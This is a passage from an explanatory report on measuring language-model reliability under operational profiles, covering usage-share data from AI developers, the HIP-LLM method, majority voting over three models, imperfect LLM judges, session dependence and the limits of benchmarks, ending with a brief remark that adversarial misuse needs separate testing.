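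| System modes | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code, API | Comparable counts across the modes |
| Functions | Topics, job tasks, types of output | Narrow tasks, including rare ones |
| Environmental variables | Some figures on language, length and choice of model | How often these conditions occur together |
| Operations | Nothing directly equivalent | Groups of requests that fail about equally often |

Differences between users can be large. In OpenAI's study, technical help made up 37 percent of work-related messages from people in computing jobs, 16 percent from engineers and scientists, and about 8 percent from everyone else. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a Microsoft study, comes closest to Musa's order of work because a language model first writes a short profile of each user from all of that user's conversations, and the researchers then use the profile to help classify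 each conversation. The profile helps when a chemistry question could be either a student's homework or part of a chemist's job. However, if the model mistakes a teacher for a student, it may misclassify many of the teacher's conversations in the same way.

Musa's step from functions to operations doesn't carry over to language models, because it depends on which requests run different code, and a language model runs the same network for a recipe as for a contract. Testers would have to group requests by how likely they are to fail, which OpenAI's categories may not do. Its category for editing a user's text could include both a two-line email and a long contract, and its category for specific information includes current events, where the answer may depend on whether the model searches the web.

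Anthropic's June report suggests how much these conditions vary. A typical work conversation that builds an app processes at least 15 times as much text as one that produces an explanation. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session for the same purpose has a single human prompt. A list of functions would count both as writing a blog post, even though the chat user has a dozen chances to correct a mistake.

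*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls OpenAI's study the most comprehensive source of data on how groups of users use ChatGPT. The paper's statistical method assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. It says that long conversations and multi-step tasks with tools need a different method, so topic shares are probably most useful for short, separate questions.

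### Privacy, rare tasks and wrong labels

Testers need actual requests to run, but developers have good reasons not to publish them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, analysed only classifiers' labels and measurements such as sentence length, and reported only totals covering more than 200 users. OpenAI's data partner released occupation figures only for groups of at least 100 users. Under that rule, 99 anaesthetists would appear only as part of a broader group of medical workers, even if wrong answers to their questions were among the most dangerous.

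Some studies add random noise to their results to protect users. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which examines image generation, used enough noise that adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any published result by at most about 4 percent. Under that limit, the standard method would add noise with a standard deviation of about 35 conversations to a single published count. This would hardly affect a category with a million conversations, but it would hide one with 20. The noise also prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their requests in different categories.

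Classification errors are another problem for rare tasks. Suppose 1 percent of messages are questions about doses of medicine. If a classifier recognises 90 percent of them but also mislabels 2 percent of all other messages as such questions, the measured share will be 2.9 percent. About two thirds of the messages counted in that share will be about something else.

Chatterji and colleagues checked their labels against human judgments of 149 WildChat messages, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. For topics, the model scored 0.56 against the majority human label, while pairs of people scored 0.47 against each other. The model was therefore about as good as a person, but people often disagreed about the topic. In *ShareChat*, the classifier matched the agreed human label for 82 of 100 English messages.

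The categories also reflect what a developer wants to know. The study of donated conversations notes that OpenAI's "practical guidance" category includes both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. The researchers still used OpenAI's categories and one of its models so they could compare their results with OpenAI's. They acknowledge that OpenAI therefore supplied both the product and the tools for measuring its use.

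### How use changes with the model and its users

OpenAI released new image-generation features in the spring of 2025. Multimedia's share rose sharply in April, then fell but stayed above its earlier level. A profile measured before the release could not have shown this demand.

Use can also move from one product to another. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help became less common on ChatGPT because programming through the API was growing fast. In Anthropic's March report, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 percent in the API between August 2025 and February 2026. But Claude Code divides one programming job into many API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. The two shares therefore measure different things, and the API share may have risen partly because each job takes more calls.

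Anthropic first included API traffic in its September 2025 report, and found more coding and office work in that traffic than on Claude.ai. In the January 2026 edition, it reported that automated use still dominated in the API, where programs rather than people usually send the requests.

Some changes are seasonal. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays, and notes that new sign-ups around February brought in more casual users. From its June edition, the index samples conversations every day instead of for one week at a time. In chat and Cowork, personal use rises from about 35 percent on weekdays to almost 50 percent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were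 eight times as common as on an average day in May. A company that tested a tax assistant on a week of traffic from May would have learned very little about its use in the busiest period.

Users also give a better model different tasks, which can make the improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones, and 20 percent of tasks are hard. Its overall success rate is 72 percent. A new version succeeds on 90 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones, which would give 84 percent on the same mix. If users respond by choosing more hard tasks, so that half are hard, the observed rate is only 75 percent.

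Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points when it compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 after it also allowed for model, country and type of use. These users may have learned what Claude does well and how to ask for it. But people who had poor results may have left within six months, and early users may have been more skilled from the start. Whatever the reason, the failure probability for a task depends on who is asking, so a company whose customers are all beginners should expect more failures than average.

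### Judging success on real traffic

Developers have begun to estimate how often their models succeed in use, as well as what people use them for. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes results from a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API transcripts from November 2025. In the API, Claude succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45 percent of those that would take more than five. Anthropic estimated that success falls to 50 percent for tasks of about 3.5 hours in the API, but only for tasks of about 19 hours on Claude.ai.

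Anthropic says the difference arises because chat users can correct the model as they go. These users may also divide a long job into parts, or bring only the long jobs they expect to work. The API figures are therefore the better guide for a company whose software sends requests automatically, even if its tasks look like those on Claude.ai. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, but transcripts often don't show whether a program later crashed or a client rejected a report.

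OpenAI's study used a classifier to look for signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025. Between May 2024 and June 2025, the average ratio of good to bad was 1.7 for multimedia, 2.7 for technical help and over 7 for self-expression.

These figures are too unreliable to use as failure probabilities. On the scale described above, the classifier's agreement with people was only 0.14, and people's agreement with each other was 0.20. When users had given a reply a thumbs-down, the classifier was about as likely to call the interaction good as bad. A user who believes a wrong answer may also thank the model for it. The improvement over time may be real, but it could partly reflect growth in requests for information and advice, which received better ratings than requests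 to produce something.

### Building a product on someone else's model

Suppose a telephone company builds a billing assistant on a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers. The developer has tested the model on 10,000 requests from its own traffic, 50 of which concern disputed bills. In the new product, disputed bills make up 80 percent of use. Even if the model passed all 50 of those tests, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure probability for disputed bills would be nearly 6 percent. The other 9,950 tests provide little evidence about how well the assistant will handle disputed bills.

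Under the proven-in-use rules discussed in connection with Ariane 5, the company can't rely on the model's long record with other customers, because a reused component must have a restricted function and a general-purpose model doesn't. The company could still apply the other conditions to its own narrow use: the same version, similar conditions of use and a reliable record of failures.

Keeping the same version means keeping more than the model's name unchanged. Zhao lists the numerical settings, the standing instructions, the method of choosing each word, the retrieval of documents, the filters, the stored replies and the routing of requests. The company can hold its own instructions and documents fixed, but it depends on the host for most of the rest. Chatterji and colleagues mention that OpenAI occasionally updates ChatGPT's models and their standing instructions, and Zhao cites a study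 that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions only months apart. A host could meet this condition by keeping a version unchanged and announcing any change to the surrounding system. Even then, the company's own instructions and documents give it a configuration that the host's other customers have never used.

The company would find it difficult to show from published shares that other customers' use is similar to its own. It would need to know how often their disputes involved long account histories, several languages or angry callers, and none of the topic lists is that detailed. The host might be able to find comparable conversations in its records and report how they went, but it would need its customers' permission and a trustworthy way to judge the results.

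Existing records of failures mostly describe problems that a customer noticed and reported. In *Beyond Capability Benchmarks*, Zhang, Miranda and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 33,000 support cases for seven families of language models at Google Cloud over 26 months. About 84 percent were requests for higher usage limits, which left 5,534 technical cases. Complaints about the quality of a model's replies were often among the three most common categories in the examples they give. They used only details such as priority, category and response time, and did not read what customers had written.

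Zhang and colleagues call these details a model's operational profile, but the details record problems and how staff handled them, whereas Musa's profile records use. The cases could help a support manager decide how many staff to hire, but nobody can calculate a failure probability from them without a count of all requests. A host can probably keep a good record of outages and rejected requests, because its own systems detect them, but not of wrong advice about a bill.

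For a modest target, the company may find it easier to test the assistant itself. Zhao gives a hypothetical requirement that, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 2.5 percent of a billing assistant's conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private information. By the zero-failure calculation described earlier, 119 independent conversations with the company's own customers would be enough if none ended in such a failure. The company would need to repeat the tests whenever the host changed the model.

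## Reliability figures for language models under a stated profile

The telephone company needs its own tests because it can't work out from published scores how often a model would fail its customers. Those scores come mostly from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. The people who assemble a benchmark choose tasks that are varied, or hard enough to separate good models from better ones, rather than drawing them at random from anyone's use. Zhao therefore considers difficult benchmarks closer to debug testing than to operational testing.

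An overall score implies a profile, even if nobody chose it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested models on two programming benchmarks (MBPP and DS-1000) and two reading comprehension benchmarks (BoolQ and RACE-H). About 85 percent of the questions come from the reading benchmarks because those are larger. Weighting the four scores by benchmark size gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a success rate of about 81 percent, but a programmer whose requests resembled the two programming benchmarks would see a rate of 48 percent.

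A benchmark can still support a claim about use if somebody shows that its tasks resemble the customer's, or reweights the results to match. Reweighting has the limits described earlier, so it cannot make results on school reading questions represent performance on billing disputes.

### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call their method HIP-LLM, where HIP stands for "hierarchical imprecise probability". They define reliability as the chance that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from a stated profile. As in the example of the two telephone customers, that chance is sⁿ, where s is the probability of success on one task. If s is 0.9, the chance is 35 percent for ten tasks.

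Testers never know s exactly, so they must average sⁿ over the possible values of s. If a model passes nine of ten tests, and every value of s seemed equally likely beforehand, the average of s is 0.83. Raising that average to the tenth power gives about 0.16, but the average of s¹⁰ is 0.26, because the high values of s contribute most of the long successful runs.

The hierarchy has three levels: the model, its domains (such as coding) and their subdomains (such as Python exercises). HIP-LLM treats domains as independent, so a failure in coding does not affect the estimate for reading. Subdomains within a domain share information. If μ is the expected success rate in the domain and ν measures how closely its subdomains cluster around μ, then a subdomain with C successes in N tests has an estimated success rate of

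(C + μν) / (N + ν)

With μ at 0.9 and ν at 30, eight successes in ten tests give an estimated success rate of 0.875, while 800 in 1,000 give 0.803. The method also estimates μ and ν from the tests. Sharing results across tasks helps with rare tasks, but it will hide a weakness that affects only one of them until testers have collected enough results on that task.

Before testing, an assessor has to describe which values of μ and ν seem plausible. HIP-LLM accepts a set of such descriptions, called priors, and reports the range of answers they produce. The range is wide when there are few tests. The set has to be chosen carefully to match the assessor's belief. In the paper's illustration, an assessor expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, but the set chosen to represent this also allows an expected rate of 0.67.

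Finally, the success rate for the whole model is Σ W_i Σ w_ij s_ij, where W_i is domain i's share of use, w_ij is subdomain j's share of use within that domain, and s_ij is the success rate in that subdomain. This is the weighted sum from the telephone example, applied first across subdomains and then across domains.

A simulation with a known success rate of 0.586 was meant to show how well the method works. In the version with the most tests and the right profile, the reported medians range from 0.578 to 0.580, but the 90 percent interval starts at 0.583. A median can't lie outside that interval, so the comparison with other methods needs repeating.

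### Changing only the mix of tasks

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2 percent on RACE-H, a test of multiple-choice questions from high-school exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 percent on BoolQ and 84 percent on RACE-H. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculated each model's reliability under three mixes of the two tests. The table shows the raw scores weighted by those mixes.

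| RACE-H's share of use | GPT-4o failures | Sonnet 4.5 failures | GPT-4o, ten successes in a row | Sonnet 4.5, ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% | 26% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% | 4% | 25% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% | 0.5% | 19% |

GPT-4o's failure rate more than triples although neither the model nor its test results have changed. Sonnet's rises by less than half, because its two scores are close together.

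None of the three mixes describes real users. The middle one comes from the sizes of the two collections, and the other two are deliberately lopsided. GPT-4o's score of 55.2 percent is also doubtful. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82 percent on the same test, and elsewhere the paper ranks GPT-4o second of four models overall, although these scores would put it last. A mistake in marking the answers could explain this. The arithmetic would apply to any model with uneven scores, but the example is poor evidence about GPT-4o.

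### Three models voting on chemical hazards

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends HIP-LLM to systems made of several models. The test system reads a saved European Chemicals Agency web page about a chemical and returns the hazard statements listed there. Three models read the page separately, and the system keeps each statement that at least two of them report.

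The calculation counts a failure if the voting program fails, or if at least two of the three models do. With v as the voting program's failure probability and Φ as the chance that at least two models fail,

θ = v + (1 − v)Φ

If the models fail independently with probabilities a, b and c, then Φ = ab + ac + bc − 2abc. Testers calculate θ for each class of demand and weight the results by each class's share of use in the profile. The study assumes that substances with one hazard statement make up 20 percent of use and substances with more than one make up 80 percent.

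Each model read the pages for nine substances ten times, which made 270 calls, three of them lost to server errors.

| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, two or more | Estimated failures per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | | | 0.036 to 0.062 |
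| Majority vote, from its own results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

Voting did much better than the two weaker models but did not clearly beat the best one, GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini never failed, so the calculated risk comes almost entirely from the other two outvoting it. They would both fail on about 4.3 percent (0.101 × 0.429) of the substances with several statements, or 3.5 percent of all demands.

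The ranges in the table reflect only the choice of prior. They leave out sampling error and treat ten readings of one page as ten independent demands. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the calculation with each substance counted once. The range for GPT-5-mini becomes 0.004 to 0.335 and the calculated range for voting becomes 0.048 to 0.407, so nine substances are too few to show which is better. Under the zero-failure calculation described earlier, nine independent successes give a 95 percent upper bound of 28 percent on the probability of failure.

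HIP-LLM's data suggest that repeated attempts can add little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1 percent of a set of MBPP tasks on the first attempt and 49.4 percent when allowed three. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 85 percent.

Different models may also fail on the same demands. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's came from three others. If Gemini's substance had been one of Qwen's three, voting would have failed on about 8 percent of demands, no better than Gemini alone. The paper adjusts for shared causes but limits the probability of shared failures to the best model's failure probability. Even the most extreme setting therefore raises the upper estimate for voting only from 0.062 to 0.072, far too little to cover this case.

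The voting program needs testing too. If it failed on 5 percent of demands, the system would be about as unreliable as Gemini. The voted results failed only once, after a server error removed one model's answer. The other two then had to agree, but one had left out a statement.

An uncertain profile widens the range further. If single-statement substances could be anything from 5 to 35 percent of use, the calculated range for voting grows from 0.036–0.062 to 0.029–0.067. The paper also gives a formula for estimating the shares from a log. If m of M requests fall in a class, the formula puts the class's share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number the assessor chooses. With s = 2 and 10 of 50 requests in the class, the share is between 0.19 and 0.23, which seems too narrow because the standard error of a share estimated from 50 requests is about 0.06. The study had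 no log and did not use the formula. It also sorted substances by the number of statements in the right answer, which nobody would know in advance in a working system.

### Zhao's user-specific claim

Zhao argues that a reliability figure applies only to a particular group of users and a particular version of a service, because different requests trigger different failures, as with customers A and B, and because users may disagree about what counts as a failure.

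Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, declines six and gets four wrong. A second answers 93 correctly and gets seven wrong. For a customer who is happy to be referred to a person when the model declines, the first model fails 4 percent of the time and the second 7 percent. For a customer who needs an answer every time, the figures are 10 and 7 percent. The two customers should choose different models even if they ask the same questions.

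Zhao's procedure begins with a written claim that specifies the users, the version of the service, what counts as one demand, which failures matter and how strong the evidence must be. The 2.5 percent limit for the billing assistant comes from such a claim. If tests gave an estimate of 1.8 percent with a 95 percent upper bound of 2.9 percent, the company should not accept the assistant on that evidence, although the true rate might well be within the limit.

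One objection is that a company can't test every group of users separately. Zhao suggests sharing information between groups, as HIP-LLM does between subdomains, and accepting that for some small groups there won't be enough evidence to support any claim. Zhao's proposal is a six-part research plan, and nobody has yet tested the parts together. Four of the difficulties the plan covers are especially important for language models.

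### Different wordings of the same request

A list of operations might have one entry for "dispute a roaming charge", but customers will word that request in thousands of ways. Write K(x | d) for the share of customers with request d who word it as x. The failure probability is then

θ = Σ p(d) Σ K(x | d) θ(x)

where θ(x) is the chance that the model fails on that wording. Suppose the assistant fails on 1 percent of carefully written disputes and 20 percent of hurried ones full of abbreviations. If 30 percent of customers write the second kind, they and the others together see a failure rate of 6.7 percent. A tester who writes every test case carefully will report 1 percent.

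Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old and fairly small, and the largest difference they could find is a poor guide to what an average user encounters. Still, the result shows that testing with a single standard wording can give misleading results.

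The company can avoid estimating K by testing on a random sample of real messages, which already contains customers' wordings in the right proportions. Adding a separate allowance for wording would count the same risk twice. A team that has to write its own test cases does need to estimate K, but it can't do so from automatically generated paraphrases, because they may change the meaning or include wordings that customers never use.

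### Judges that make mistakes

Measuring a failure rate requires deciding whether each conversation failed. Experts are expensive and sometimes disagree, so developers often use another language model as the judge. Zhao notes that such judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers like their own. People also miss errors. In a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which Zhao also cites, models trained to follow instructions were correct more often but declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. The human participants overlooked some of these wrong answers.

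Suppose 1.8 percent of conversations fail, and a judge catches 80 percent of the failures but also rejects 2 percent of the good conversations. As with the rare questions about doses of medicine, false alarms inflate the measured rate, here to 3.4 percent. If the company knows the judge's two error rates, it can correct for this:

θ = (0.034 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.018

However, the corrected figure is sensitive to errors in the judge's estimated false-alarm rate. If the company mistakenly believed that this rate was 3 percent, it would calculate a failure rate of about 0.5 percent and accept the assistant too easily. When failures are rare, a small mistake about the judge's accuracy affects the figure more than a large number of extra tests would.

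Zhao recommends having experts check a sample of the judge's decisions, including conversations from each important group of requests. Comparing two judges is a weaker check because they may share the same bias. The confidence bound should also account for the judge's error rates, and will be wider as a result.

### Turns that depend on each other

In a conversation, an early mistake can cause later ones. If the assistant misreads a bill in its first reply, the next five replies may all be wrong. Counting each reply as an independent test would then overstate the evidence. For the billing assistant, Zhao proposes treating the whole conversation as one demand and resetting the assistant before the next. Frankl and colleagues proposed the same solution for programs with memory.

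Conversations can still fail for a shared reason. An out-of-date policy document might make the model mishandle every roaming dispute for a week, so 119 conversations from a single afternoon are weaker evidence than 119 spread over several months.

Some users keep one session open for many tasks, and HIP-LLM does not apply to them. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, therefore add an unobserved state to the method. The state affects the chance of success and can change after every task, according to fixed probabilities like those in a usage model. If s_i is the success rate in state i and a_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j, the chance of n successes starting from state i is

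R_i(n) = s_i Σ a_ij R_j(n − 1)

Researchers ran benchmark tasks one after another in long conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. For Claude's reading tasks, they chose a statistical model with three states, whose success rates were 95, 66 and 16 percent. Their intervals were wider than HIP-LLM's, and they concluded that assuming independence may produce overconfident estimates.

The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. The later results were only 1.24 times as probable under the three-state model as under a model with no hidden states. Shuffling the results, which should destroy any dependence, slightly widened the interval, from 0.218 to 0.228. In a simulation with independent tasks, the new model's interval was still more than five times as wide as HIP-LLM's. Most of the extra width therefore seems to come from the model's larger number of unknowns. The fitted states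 would also imply a success rate of about 69 percent in a very long session, while the paper reports 89 percent for the next task.

Mistakes in real conversations could still depend strongly on one another. The sessions consisted of unrelated benchmark questions, so a mistake on one was unlikely to cause a mistake on the next. According to the paper, its results are not direct evidence about real use. Reliability is even harder to assess for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Zhao suggests that the demand may have to be a complete mission, with damage along the way counted as a failure even if the final answer is right.

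### What to repeat after a change

A reliability figure can go out of date when the service, its use or the judge changes. Zhao separates these changes because each affects a different part of the evidence. If only the mix of requests changes, the company can reweight its existing results, provided it tested every kind of request often enough. If it replaces the judge, it can mark the stored conversations again. A change to the model or its instructions requires new conversations.

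Zhao recommends recording the versions of all three with each result, along with a review date and a list of changes that require an earlier review. Small regular checks could fill the time between full tests, but they need a rule for repeated decisions. If a company tests 20 unacceptable versions, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one will pass is 64 percent.

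### What general benchmarks do well

Most organisations can't run a full operational test of every model they might use, but they can make a shortlist from benchmark scores with much less work. Benchmarks are also good for comparing models, because all the models answer the same questions. Suppose two models score 90 and 88 percent on 1,000 questions. If each model had answered a separate sample of questions, the 2-point difference would have a standard error of 1.4 points. If both answer the same questions, and exactly one model is right on 4 percent of them, the standard error is 0.6 points. Developers can also use the same questions to notice when a new version is worse.

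Statistical methods can also extract more information from benchmark results than the raw score provides. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, uses statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question. As Executive Gov explains, the publication separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on a wider population of similar ones. If a language model always gives the same answers and gets 450 of 500 questions right, its accuracy on those questions is exactly 90 percent, but as an estimate for the wider population that figure has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

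Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe two earlier methods that also treat questions as a sample. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends error bars that allow for related questions, such as several about one passage. HiBayES uses a hierarchy much like HIP-LLM's. Neither method includes a stated profile, so the results apply to whatever population the questions represent. A company that samples questions from its customers' requests could use either method to estimate the model's failure rate for those customers.

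Benchmarks lose value if their answers end up in a model's training data. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that keeps its test data hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside experts can contribute data and receive results for leading models. A hospital would get something close to an operational test if it contributed a random sample of its own questions instead of its hardest cases, which would make another benchmark.

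It is still unclear how far ordinary benchmark scores differ from results in use. Researchers at Princeton University ran 14 models more than 500 times and measured twelve aspects of reliability. They say their findings, which they call preliminary, agree with a growing number of reports that agents do worse in use than on benchmarks.

### Users who search for failures

Like the figures for ordinary programs, these do not cover attackers, who choose requests they expect to cause failures. Suppose the billing assistant discloses private information in one ordinary conversation in 10,000. A customer who contacts it once a month has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing this in a year. An attacker who automates 10,000 varied conversations has a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once, even with no skill at choosing what to write. The attacker can then repeat or publish the wording that worked.

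Adding attackers to the profile as another group of users would not solve the problem, because they change their requests when the company blocks the ones that work. Last month's attacks are therefore not a sample of next month's. For this reason, Zhao leaves security to a separate argument, based on deliberate attacks and the worst that an attacker could achieve. NIST makes a similar division in its ARIA programme. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes separate stages for malicious use, imitated by specialists, and realistic use by ordinary people.

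The telephone company needs both kinds of test before it gives the assistant access to customers' accounts. It could use the failure rate in ordinary conversations to estimate how many complaints to expect, but even a low rate wouldn't show how easily a stranger could obtain someone else's bill. The company would have to pay skilled people to attempt it.
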